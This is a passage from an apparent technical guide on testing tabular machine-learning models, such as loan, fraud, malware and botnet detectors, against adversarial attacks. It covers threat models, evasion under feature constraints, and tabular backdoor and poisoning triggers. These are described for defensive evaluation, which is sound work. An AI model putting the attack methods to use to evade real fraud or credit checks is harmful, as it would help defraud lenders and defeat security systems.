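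An existing attack on decision trees flipped the model's decision in 75% of cases, but every altered row broke a constraint, so its real success rate was 0%. Ghamizi and colleagues then built a search for valid rows that combined a wrong decision with a large overdraft. It found valid adversarial examples for 8.45% of the overdrafts. After they retrained the model on these examples, the same attack failed under similar conditions, although a different attack might still have succeeded.

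This is strong evidence that ignoring constraints can completely distort a result, but outsiders cannot check the details. A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from naming the columns or stating the exact rules, so the researchers published a replication on Lending Club data instead.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues used two datasets from a large banking group, with about 549,000 and 471,000 transfers made between 2012 and 2015. Their attacker trained a substitute fraud detector and submitted only the candidate payments that the substitute judged legitimate. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks got past the real detectors, depending on the detector. But the datasets contained only transfers by genuine customers, so the researchers created the frauds with the help of banking experts. The detectors learned from these invented frauds and might have done better or worse after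 training on real ones. An earlier paper, *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018), used data from one of Italy's largest banks.

Such studies are rare partly because banks seldom share their data. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few attack studies on fraud detection and called for more public data. It also noted that a German loan dataset used in attack experiments is much smaller and less imbalanced than most banks' transaction data. All three company tests described here concern banks, so they offer little guidance on the kinds of orders, invoices and production records SAP holds.

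### Public substitutes

Several public collections resemble company data more than the usual benchmarks do, but their makers designed them to compare accuracy. One of them, TabReD, has eight industrial tasks. Kim and colleagues describe its tables as highly numerical, and *STRABLE* reports that TabReD's makers removed the raw text. TabReD is therefore poorly suited to testing attacks that swap codes or reword descriptions.

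SALT keeps the links between business tables, which makes it useful for studying computed columns. However, its eight tasks all involve filling in fields of sales orders, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from interfering with them. TableShift tests models on rows deliberately chosen to have a different origin from the training rows. This measures how well a model performs under new conditions, but no attacker chooses the changes.

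*STRABLE* keeps its text raw. About 17% of its text columns hold structured codes, and the median text column has around 1,200 distinct values, so it can be used to test whether an attack can handle columns with many possible values. But only 0.5% of the text columns are identifiers, and only 32 of its 108 tasks are classification. It also includes only the most recent year of each source, so it can't be used for tests across several years.

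None of the four collections describes an attacker or lists the columns an attacker could change. TabularBench, a robustness benchmark with five datasets, enforces constraints, but Dyrmishi and colleagues consider its scope limited. A company should therefore test mainly on its own tables. Adding a public dataset from a field with real attackers, such as phishing or botnet detection, would let outsiders compare the result with published work.

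### When the test data comes from somewhere else

A model can score very well on one dataset and be nearly useless on another of the same kind. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* with six public datasets of Windows programs. All six describe each program with the same 2,381 numbers, so a model trained on one can run on the others.

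The researchers trained one set of tree ensembles on two datasets, EMBER and BODMAS, whose files date from 2020 or earlier. They trained a second set on the same data plus ERMDS, a collection of programs that its makers had disguised to make them harder to analyse (obfuscated). The table shows the share of malware that LightGBM, one type of ensemble, detected at a threshold where it wrongly flags one harmless program in a thousand.

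| Test data | Trained without ERMDS | Trained with ERMDS |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rows from the training datasets | 91.25% | 89.61% |
| TRITIUM: malware found in the field in 2022 | 81.10% | 77.54% |
| INFERNO: malware built with security testers' tools | 81.91% | 45.15% |
| SOREL-20M: a large collection from 2017–2019 | 14.78% | 0.19% |
| ERMDS: obfuscated programs from 2022 | 2.97% | part of the training data |

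Age alone cannot explain these results. The model did well on TRITIUM, which is newer than its training data, and badly on SOREL-20M, which is older than part of it. Where the files came from and how they were disguised seem to matter more than age. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes TRITIUM as coming from the same general period as the training data, but the dates in the study put it about two years later.

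Training on obfuscated files lowered the model's detection rate on every other dataset, almost to zero on SOREL-20M. A company that retrains its model on attacked examples should therefore test it again on ordinary data from several sources.

The drop from 91% to 3% on ERMDS comes from disguises that existed before the researchers trained the model, and nobody in the study adapted an attack to it. A determined attacker might therefore not need the searches that security tests usually run.

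### Sampling errors and leaks

Data from the right source can still produce a misleading result if the tester combines or splits it badly. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data does not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, where the model learns from information it would not have in practice, was at least partly present in 73%.

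An experiment with Drebin, an Android malware detector, shows how sampling bias works. In a dataset of 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, Drebin found 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it found only 84.6%, though accuracy hardly moved, from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first dataset, Google's store address was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

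This kind of shortcut also distorts an attack test. An attacker could fool the detector by adding the store's address to a malicious app, and the tester would report a serious weakness that comes from how the researchers assembled the data. A model trained on apps from a single store might not have it.

Shortcuts of this kind are common in security data. Arp and colleagues examined a recording of a botnet attack in which all normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. A simple rule that counted packets beat a complex neural detector at low false-alarm rates. *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, by Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues, reports scores above 99% across 11 academic malware datasets, with simple models at most a few percentage points behind complex ones. They also found single features that dominated the results. Training a very simple model before running any attack is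 therefore worthwhile. If one column is enough for near-perfect accuracy, the tester should find out why.

Data leakage can make a model look more secure than it is. Suppose a loan table includes the amount the lender recovered after a default. This column reveals whether the borrower defaulted, and no applicant can change it, so a model that relies on it will have high clean accuracy and resist nearly every attack on the other columns. But the column is empty when the lender decides on a new loan, so the model loses both its accuracy and its robustness. The tester should remove every column whose value was not known when the decision was made.

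Preparing the data can also leak information. If the tester computes the scale of each column from all rows, the test rows influence the model and may also change the attacker's budget. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by computing the scales from the training rows alone. If the same customer appears in both the training and the test rows, the model may recognise the customer instead of the fraud, so all of a customer's rows should go on the same side of the split.

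A random split creates a further leak because it mixes past and future. The model may learn a new type of fraud from payments made in June and then "detect" it in payments made in May. Splitting by date prevents this, but the tester must also consider when each outcome became known. For a model trained on 1 January 2025 to predict whether customers repay 36-month loans, only loans issued by 1 January 2022 have run their full term. Adding newer loans that have already defaulted would make defaults look too common, because most good loans from the same period are still running.

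A split by date also lets the tester separate drift from the effect of an attack. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a random split, 80% accurate on later rows, and 60% accurate when an attacker changes those later rows. The attack accounts for 20 percentage points of the loss, and drift accounts for the other 10.

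## Describing the attacker: aims, knowledge and access

How much accuracy a model loses under attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network on loans it should reject. It rejected 68.1% of them before any attack. That figure fell to 0.1% against an attacker who knew the model and the rules linking the columns, but was 68.0% against one who knew neither and had only similar loan data.

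Robust accuracy means little without its threat model. The tester should write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do before running any attack, because it is tempting to choose the attacker who makes the model look best once the results are known.

### Aims

The attacker's aim should fit in one sentence, such as "a borrower whom the model would reject wants it to approve the loan". This sentence determines which rows to attack, namely those in the critical class that the model currently classifies correctly.

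*Tabular Bench* by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) specifies which prediction the attacker tries to change in each of its five datasets. The motive is easy to understand for four of them: malicious connections, malicious software, malicious web addresses and rejected loan requests. The fifth is the prediction that an intensive-care patient will survive, and it is hard to see who would benefit from changing it. If a tester cannot identify who would benefit, the test may still be useful, but it measures stability rather than security.

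Some attackers want the opposite error. For instance, a competitor might try to get payments from a shop's honest customers blocked. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates such aims. In an integrity violation, the model makes the predictions the attacker wants. In an availability breakdown, other people lose reliable use of the system. In a privacy compromise, the model leaks its training data or its own workings. Evasion is an integrity violation, while blocking honest customers is closer to an availability breakdown and needs a separate test because the rows to attack are different.

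Researchers also distinguish targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer will do. Of the 61 attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 38 can only be run untargeted. The distinction does not matter for a model with two classes, since there is only one wrong answer. But a tester needs a targeted attack for a model that sends each invoice to one of 200 clerks.

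### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box and black-box attackers, as well as gray-box attackers, who know part of the system. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 32 attacks are black-box, 23 are white-box and 6 are gray-box.

These labels are too coarse for a table. Two attackers may both lack the model's parameters, yet one has a stolen copy of the customer database and the other has only the application form. A threat model should therefore answer four questions separately:

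- Does the attacker know the type of model and its parameters?
- Does the attacker have the training data, part of it, or similar data from elsewhere?
- Does the attacker know the constraints, such as the annuity formula?
- Does the attacker know which columns the company adds before the model sees the row?

Some columns are computed, such as a customer's average payment over 30 days, and Simonetto and colleagues describe these as secret and inaccessible to the attacker. If the tester gives the attack program the full row, the program can use columns that an applicant would not know exist. That is acceptable in a worst-case test, provided the tester discloses it in the report.

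### Access

The tester has to decide how many queries the attacker may make, as well as which features the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but the work they cite is mostly on other kinds of data. Simonetto and colleagues allowed between 2,500 and 40,000 queries per row. A borrower who sends one application a day would need almost seven years to make 2,500 queries, while a lender whose website gives instant quotes to anonymous visitors may receive that many in an hour.

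Access also includes what the model returns. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence, so the attacker can tell that a change helped even when the decision stayed the same. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. The 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues describes its query-only attacker as receiving a yes or no, but the search it runs for that attacker uses the model's probabilities. Its query results therefore probably overstate what someone could do against a lender that only approves or declines.

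Slow feedback also limits the attacker. A card thief learns within seconds whether a payment went through, while a loan applicant may wait days for a decision. The model may have changed by the time the answer arrives.

Finally, the company may check rows before the model scores them. In both studies by Simonetto and colleagues, a monitoring system quarantines any row that breaks a constraint, and the attacker gets a rejection. The 2023 study then restores the original row and counts the attack as a failure. This scoring leaves out two effects of real checks. Repeated odd rows may alert the company and get the account closed, but the attacker can also learn an unknown rule from an error message such as "the instalment does not match the loan amount".

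### Changing the row and changing the real thing

An attack program edits numbers in a row, but a criminal has to edit the thing that the row describes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out the relation between the two in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Their problem space contains the real objects, such as programs, and their feature space contains the rows that the model reads. Write z for the object and φ for the software that turns it into a row, so that x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to x. A problem-space attack looks for a transformation T of the object itself, and the resulting row is

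φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, the columns that change although the attacker did not set out to change them.

The loan application shows where η comes from. If the applicant overstates yearly income as 60,000 instead of 48,000, that change is δ. A lender that prices loans by risk may then offer 11% instead of 12%, which lowers the monthly instalment from 332.14 to 327.39. If the lender also computes the instalment as a share of monthly income, that column falls from 8.3% to 6.5%. The applicant changed one field, but four of the model's inputs change. Here the side effects probably help the attacker, but they could equally hurt, because they are not tied to the direction in which the model is weak.

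The botnet dataset in the 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues describes network traffic in 756 columns, many of them totals of connections, packets and bytes for each port. Its constraints let the attacker add connections but not remove them. Each added connection also adds packets, bytes and time, so the attacker cannot raise one total without raising others.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four things, and they illustrate them with malicious Android apps:

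1. **Available transformations.** Their attacker only adds code to the app, taken from harmless apps, and never removes any.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The app must still do its damage. The added code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs.
3. **Plausibility.** The result should look like a real app. No inserted piece may add more than one new permission, and none may add a permission that Android lists as dangerous.
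4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** Ordinary software may undo the change before the model sees it. The false condition is therefore hard to evaluate without running the app, so that tools which strip out dead code leave it alone.

The fourth item is easy to overlook with tabular data. If a bank rounds incomes to the nearest thousand, an attack that raises an income from 48,000 to 48,300 has no effect.

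Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the Drebin malware detector and a hardened version of it, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of both. They first collected up to five pieces of code for each of the 500 features that counted most strongly as signs of a harmless app. They measured each piece's side effects by inserting it into a nearly empty app. For each malicious app, the attack then added the most useful pieces until the detector classified the app as harmless. It produced an evasive version of every app that the code-analysis software could process, usually within minutes. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software crashed, so an attacker using the same software would convert somewhat fewer.

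Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. The converse fails, because an altered row may not correspond to any real object. Attacking the columns directly can therefore overstate the risk but not understate it, as long as the search is thorough and the test allows everything a real attacker could do. A tight limit on the size of δ can easily break the second condition, because a real attacker has no reason to keep δ small and can add a large block of harmless code that changes many columns at once.

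Attacking the columns takes far less work than building real objects, and Simonetto and colleagues cite experiments on text, malware and botnets which suggest that constrained column attacks can substitute for full problem-space attacks. A reasonable compromise is to attack the columns, then rebuild a sample of the successful rows as actual applications or payments and send them through the company's whole system. If half of them no longer fool the model, the column-level success rate was about double the real one.

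### How results move with access

The 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues has ten threat models, made up of five levels of access, each with one version where the attacker knows the constraints and one where they do not. At level A the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and at level B they can only query it. At the other three levels the attacker has no access to the model and trains a surrogate instead, using the full training data (C), a tenth of it (D), or separate data from the same source (E).

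The table shows robust accuracy without adversarial training for one of the three architectures tested, a regularization learning network. All the attacked rows belong to the critical class.

| Attacker | Phishing | Loans | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 68.1% | 97.8% |
| A: full access, knows the constraints | 12.3% | 0.1% | 94.0% |
| A: full access, does not know them | 22.4% | 54.2% | 97.4% |
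| B: 10,000 queries, knows the constraints | 23.6% | 0.6% | 94.0% |
| B: 40,000 queries, knows the constraints | 13.4% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| C: full training data, knows the constraints | 39.7% | 18.5% | 97.8% |
| D: a tenth of the training data, knows the constraints | 53.3% | 30.9% | 97.8% |
| E: separate data, knows the constraints | 51.8% | 23.1% | 97.8% |
| E: separate data, does not know them | 53.0% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

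Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge" on all three datasets, but the results support this more clearly for loans than for phishing. Not knowing the constraints makes the attacker from level E harmless on the loan data, but reduces the attack's effect by only about one percentage point on the phishing data. The difference is probably due to the kind of constraint. Some phishing constraints are loose, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, and an attack may satisfy them by luck. The loan constraints include equations, which an attacker unaware of them will almost certainly break.

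That protection may be weak in practice. The annuity formula is in finance textbooks, so a lender should not assume that applicants don't know it.

Their other conclusion, that an attacker does not need the training data, is better supported by the phishing and loan data. An attacker with separate loan data cut accuracy to 23.1%, not far from the 18.5% reached with the lender's own data. No surrogate attack worked on the botnet data.

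The botnet column also contains the most useful warning in the study. The attack with full access left the model at 94.0%, which looks like excellent robustness. An attacker who could only send queries, but could send four times as many, brought it down to 1.0%. More knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, since someone with full access can also send queries. The white-box test simply stopped searching too early. (More searching does not always help: on the loan data the larger number of queries gave a slightly weaker attack.)

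### The worst case or a realistic attacker?

In principle, a white-box test gives an upper bound on what any attacker who has the same aims and can change the same columns could achieve. Vassilev and colleagues give this and the evaluation of defences as the main reasons for running one. Pierazzi and colleagues add the old cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

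Attackers who compute gradients may not exist. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a single real attacker who did. In their best-known case, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, they examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

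*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the system does not answer their queries, and the columns depend on one another. According to the paper, the most practical attack is to change inputs blindly, without any knowledge of the model, and resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks are probably not worth having.

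This is a fair description of many attackers, but the phishing case is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only pages the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the analysts, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks, whatever method produced them.

Regardless of what attackers do today, a patient attacker can find the same weak points without gradients, which only make the search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as running much the same search, but trying random changes and keeping the best one. The argument is stronger for tabular data, where searching without gradients is often the better attack. Against another of the networks in the 2023 study by Simonetto and colleagues, two gradient attacks on the botnet data had no effect, while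 a genetic search that used only the model's outputs cut accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%.

An attacker who cannot query a model can still attack it through a surrogate, even if the model is a tree ensemble. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, assumed an attacker who had stolen the data of an electric-vehicle charging network but knew nothing about the model. They trained a small neural network on that data, attacked it, and passed the altered rows to six other models. At a budget of 0.31, the share of anomalies that CatBoost detected fell from 92.1% to 68.5%. The share detected by a neural network fell less, from 92.7% to 77.6%, so using trees gave no protection here. The true risk may be lower, because the anomalies were random alterations of normal records and the attack, though it kept each column within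 its range, apparently enforced no links between columns such as energy and cost.

The objection is a good reason to add a realistic test, but not to drop the white-box one. A company should run both and report the results. The gap between them shows how much of its protection depends on attackers' ignorance, and the company can then consider how long that ignorance is likely to last.

### Attacks other than evasion

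Evasion, which means fooling the finished model, is one class of attack in NIST's taxonomy. An attacker who cannot do this may try to corrupt the model's training or steal information from the model. Each class requires certain capabilities, and it belongs in the evaluation if anyone outside the company's trusted staff can obtain them.

| Attack | NIST identifier | What the attacker must control |
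|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | The row to be scored |
| Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 | The row to be scored, and queries |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Some training rows |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Some training rows and the row to be scored |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Queries |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Queries |

A report should give the names as well as the identifiers. Since June 2025, the web page for NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the list of identifiers begins.

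**Poisoned training data.** Poisoning is usually measured by the accuracy a model loses after retraining on corrupted rows. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) changed 10% of the training labels for three older kinds of model. A random forest lost only 0.21% on images of handwritten digits when the labels were chosen at random, but 13.68% on news texts when the attack chose examples that a surrogate model classified with high confidence. The two figures come from different datasets, and neither dataset is tabular. Company tables differ in that customers create the rows. A group of borrowers could take out and repay many small loans with an unusual profile, so that the model learns to rate that profile as safe, without falsifying any labels. Any company that retrains on its own customers' records should test for poisoning and measure the loss in the critical class.

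In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training rows that share a trigger, and later adds the trigger to a row that should be rejected. Evaluators compare the share of such rows that the model approves with and without the trigger. If it approves 930 of 1,000 bad applications with the trigger and 50 without it, the backdoor accounts for 880 approvals. Evaluators should also report accuracy on rows without the trigger, since a good backdoor leaves it unchanged. In an image the trigger may be a small patch, but in a table it has to consist of values that a form accepts, such as a loan of exactly 9,137 for a boat. No reviewer would find that amount odd, but the instalment must still match it. The test matters most when an outside supplier provides the data or trains the model.

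**Poisoned context rows.** A row planted in the context of a tabular foundation model can take effect without retraining. NIST's list of attacks on predictive models has no separate entry for this, and data poisoning is the closest match. A sensible measure is the number of planted rows needed to flip the decision on a chosen applicant. The tester should also find out how the company selects the context. If it picks past customers who resemble the applicant, an attacker needs to plant only a few similar rows. If it draws rows at random from a million, a handful of planted ones will rarely appear in the context.

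In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to train a copy of the model. Success is measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* reports fidelity of up to 96.22% for linear models with at most 10,000 queries, on images and text. On tabular data with a rare critical class, fidelity can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy. If the original flags very few payments, a copy that approves every payment still has almost perfect fidelity. The tester should therefore compute fidelity separately on the flagged payments, and check whether attacks prepared on the copy also fool the original. The evaluation should include extraction wherever outsiders can send many queries.

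**Membership inference** tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Average accuracy is a poor measure of its success. Suppose an attack examines 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who were not, and labels 60 of the first group and 10 of the second as members. Its accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than chance, yet 60 of the 70 people it labels as members really were in the data. The tester should therefore report the share of members the attack finds at a low false alarm rate, here 6% at 1%. Tabular data needs particular care because unusual combinations of values are easy to recognise, and because membership can itself be secret, as in a table of patients who all have one disease. NIST treats data reconstruction, which recovers the contents of the records, as a separate class of attack. Both attacks should be tested when the records are confidential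 and outsiders can see the model's scores, but neither test measures resistance to evasion.

### A threat model for the loan application

Suppose the model rejects the applicant with an income of 48,000 who wants 10,000 over 36 months. The attacker's influence over the row looks like this:

| Column | What the applicant can do | What the attack program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | Overstate it, unless the lender checks payslips | Raise it |
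| Employment status | Misstate it, with the same limit | Swap it for another whole category |
| Loan amount | Ask for less or more | Change it within the lender's limits |
| Term | Choose another | Swap it for another term on offer |
| Yearly interest rate | Nothing directly | Recompute it with the lender's pricing rule |
| Monthly instalment | Nothing directly | Recompute it with the annuity formula |

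The rest of the threat model has one column for the worst case and one for a realistic applicant. The numbers for the applicant are illustrative, and a lender should replace them with its own.

| Question | Worst case | Realistic applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Approval of a loan that the model rejects | The same |
| Rows to attack | Loans that ended in default and that the model correctly rejects | The same |
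| Model | Knows it completely | Does not know it |
| Data | Has the training data | Has public loan data |
| Constraints | Knows them all | Knows the annuity formula and the limits on the form |
| Hidden columns | Knows how the lender computes them | Does not know they exist |
| Queries | As many as the search can use, with scores | Three applications, each answered yes or no after two days |
| Rows that break a constraint | Count as failures | Count as failures and use up an application |
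| Other attacks | Poisoning, if the lender retrains on its own loans | The same, if borrowers could act as a group |

An evaluation should count successes that rely on false information separately from those that rely on truthful changes. A loan applicant who is approved after inventing a higher income has deceived the lender, but one who is approved after asking for 9,000 instead of 10,000 will receive a smaller, less risky loan, so that approval may well be correct.

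## Stating which rows are possible

The result of a test can depend entirely on the constraints, as Ghamizi and colleagues found with the bank's overdraft model. A tester should therefore write the constraints down before running any attack, in a form that software can check, and then verify whether they are correct.

### Three kinds of constraint

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. Mutability constraints specify which columns the attacker cannot change, and the threat model already lists these columns. Structural constraints limit the values of a single column. For example, an age must be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a one-hot code must have exactly one 1. Inter-feature dependencies link columns to each other, as the annuity formula does.

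The four datasets that Simonetto and colleagues used show how much the third kind varies:

| Data | Rules linking columns | Of these, linear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 10 | 3 | The instalment follows from amount, rate and term |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 326 | No packet is larger than 1,500 bytes |
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 7 | An address that contains "http" also contains a slash |
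| Malware | 7 | 4 | A program cannot use more listed functions than its total number of imported functions |

These counts depend partly on how thoroughly people searched for rules. The malware data has 24,222 columns, so seven linking rules are almost certainly too few. The structural limits on the loan data are too strict, because Simonetto and colleagues took each column's minimum and maximum from the training data, so an applicant who earns one dollar more than anyone in that data would count as impossible.

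### From a rule to a penalty

A search needs a measure of how badly a row breaks a rule, because a nearly valid row is a better place to continue from than one that is far off. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty, which is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. For example, if a lender offers at most 40,000 over either 36 or 60 months and an attack produces a loan of 45,000 over 41 months, the penalties for the amount and the term are both above zero.

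| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) | Amount at most 40,000: penalty 5,000 |
| a is one of several values | Distance to the nearest one | Term of 36 or 60: penalty 5 |
| a equals b | Absolute difference between a and b | Instalment of 340.00 where the formula gives 332.14: penalty 7.86 |
| Both of two rules hold | Sum of their penalties | Amount and term: 5,000 + 5 = 5,005 |
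| At least one of two rules holds | Smaller of their penalties | Amount or term: 5 |

A rule may also refer to the original row. If a botnet operator can add connections but not remove them, the penalty is max(0, original number − new number).

The tester first has to rewrite an "if" rule as an "or" rule. "If the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "the address contains no 'http', or it contains at least one slash". An address with one "http" and no slash has a penalty of 1 on each side, so its overall penalty is 1. For a strict inequality, "a is less than b", Simonetto and colleagues add only a tiny constant to a − b. If the tester writes "more than zero slashes" instead of "at least one", the same address gets a penalty close to zero, which has little effect on the search.

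Another difficulty is that nearly all of the sum of 5,005 comes from the amount, so a search would correct the amount and neglect the term. Scaling every column to between 0 and 1, as Simonetto and colleagues do, reduces this problem. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) goes further by giving each rule its own multiplier, so the tester can make some rules stricter than others.

An attack can subtract the total of the penalties from the loss it tries to raise. Simonetto and colleagues did this with PGD. On a neural network for loans, 61.68% of the altered rows were valid and 22.03% fooled the model, but only 9.85% met both conditions. On botnet traffic the attack produced no valid adversarial examples, because the gradients of so many penalties conflicted. A genetic search with the same penalties succeeded on 97.48% of the loans and all of the botnet rows, so the gradient method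 caused the poor results, not the rules.

### Repairing a row

For an equation, it is easiest to let the attack change only the free columns and compute the others from them. Suppose the attack changes the term of the loan application from 36 to 60 months. The amount is still 10,000 and the monthly rate 0.01, and 1.01 to the power 60 is 1.81670, so the instalment must become

10,000 × 0.01 × 1.81670 / 0.81670 = 222.44

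If the attack leaves the old instalment of 332.14 in place, the row breaks the rule by 109.70.

The tester also has to state which column to compute from which. Otherwise, a general-purpose solver might keep the instalment at 332.14 and raise the loan to about 14,931. That also satisfies the formula, but the applicant would now be asking for almost 50% more. If the table has a column for the instalment as a share of income, the software must compute the instalment before the share.

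Valid rows can fail a correct equation because their values are rounded. The exact instalment for the original loan is 332.1431, but the table holds 332.14, so the lender's own row is invalid under a strict equality. Allowing a tolerance of half a cent solves this.

In botnet data, one action by the attacker changes many columns. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes an attack framework called FENCE that handles this by picking the column with the largest gradient and updating its whole family of related columns. According to Simonetto and colleagues, however, the published code is too closely tied to botnet data for testers to reuse it elsewhere.

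Some columns depend on others without any known formula. For these, Itzhakev and colleagues train a regression model on genuine rows to predict the dependent column from all the others, and insert its prediction after each change. They applied this to four columns of intensive-care data, including a patient's highest and lowest blood pressure on the first day. The predictions are typical values and don't guarantee that the row is possible. Because a separate model predicts each column, the predicted lowest pressure could exceed the predicted highest, so the tester still needs an explicit rule to prevent this.

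Repairing a row changes it after the attack has found it, so the model must score it again. Simonetto and colleagues ran ordinary PGD and then passed its results to a solver, which looked for the nearest valid row. On botnet traffic, every repaired row was valid, but the model misclassified none of them. On loans, the solver could repair only 2.43% of the rows, and the model misclassified none of those either.

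### Where the rules come from

Documentation is the best source for rules that hold by definition. Simonetto and colleagues used Microsoft's description of the Windows program format to decide which malware columns an attacker must not change. Documentation rarely covers business practice, so experts are needed for those rules. Itzhakev and colleagues had a domain expert choose the editable columns in all of their datasets.

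Experts can mistake a common pattern in the data for a rule about which rows are possible. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) lists four hand-made rules for a public table of bank customers and uses them as the truth when judging other rules. One is that a customer with no earlier contact has no earlier outcome, which is true by definition. Another is that every student is single and at most 35 years old. That holds for 99.8% of the rows, but a married student could become a customer. A third, that everyone in an administrative job has a secondary education, holds for every row, but a university graduate can take an office job.

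A useful test is to ask what would happen if somebody submitted a row that breaks the rule. Nobody can submit a wrong instalment if the lender's software computes it, but an attacker can break a rule that only describes customers so far.

A missing rule lets the attack succeed with rows that cannot exist, so the model looks weaker than it is. Without the annuity formula, for instance, an attack may win approval for a 60-month loan with an instalment of 100. A false rule makes the model look stronger than it is by excluding rows that an attacker could submit. Under the false rule that nobody borrows less than 10,000 over 60 months, the test will never try 9,000, even if that request would fool the model. This second error is worse for a security test because the report will not show the attacks that the rule excluded.

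### Learning rules from data

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, and an alternative is to extract them from the table. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) does this with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule that can be written in a certain form and deletes any that a genuine row breaks.

Their example is a network log with two columns, protocol and service. It contains SSH over TCP, DNS over both TCP and UDP, and NTP over UDP. Two of the surviving rules are "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". The first excludes SSH over UDP and the second excludes NTP over TCP, the two combinations that never occur.

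Sheatsley and colleagues wanted to model the least restricted attacker, so their experiments used the most permissive rules the method can learn, with each rule naming only one value per column. Under that restriction, the small example above yields no rules, because the four genuine combinations between them violate all six candidate rules. Larger tables do yield rules, 5,330 for the NSL-KDD network data and 1,995 for a phishing dataset, but these probably miss many real dependencies.

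The method also scales badly. Even in its permissive form, the number of candidate rules is the product of the number of distinct values in each column. To reduce this number, Sheatsley and colleagues grouped continuous values into ranges and cut the network data from 41 columns to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. A company table with several columns of codes, each with many distinct values, would have far too many candidates to check.

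Sheatsley and colleagues then attacked neural networks with PGD and found that up to 82% of the altered rows broke the learned rules. They used a solver to try to repair these rows by changing at most a fifth of the columns, and on the phishing data this restored 34% of the model's accuracy. They conclude that constraints make a model more robust.

That conclusion is too strong, because they counted every row that the solver failed to repair as correctly classified, and on the phishing data it failed on about 40% of the PGD rows. Part of the apparent robustness therefore comes from the weakness of one attack and one repair method. The solver could repair almost all the rows from their alternative attack, which changes one column at a time. Ben-Tov and colleagues later attacked a phishing model under rules learned the same way, and 87.6% of their altered rows were both valid and misclassified,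 compared with at most 60% in the earlier work.

#### CaFA

Ben-Tov and colleagues built CaFA around a different kind of rule, the denial constraint, which names a combination of comparisons between two rows that must never occur. For example, a constraint might say that no loan may have at least the amount of another, the same term and the same rate, but a lower instalment. If the table contains a loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 298.93, then a loan of 10,000 on the same terms cannot have an instalment of 250. It could still have one of 310, though the correct figure is 332.14, because such rules can narrow down the values an equation allows without reproducing the equation.

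CaFA works in three stages:

1. A database tool called FastADC extracts denial constraints from the training rows. It keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the data breaks it, so that a few faulty records do not remove a useful rule. CaFA ranks the rules and keeps the best ones, each with a genuine row to compare against.
2. A version of PGD adapted to tables looks for a row that fools the model. It scales its steps to each column's range, rounds whole numbers, and swaps entire categories.
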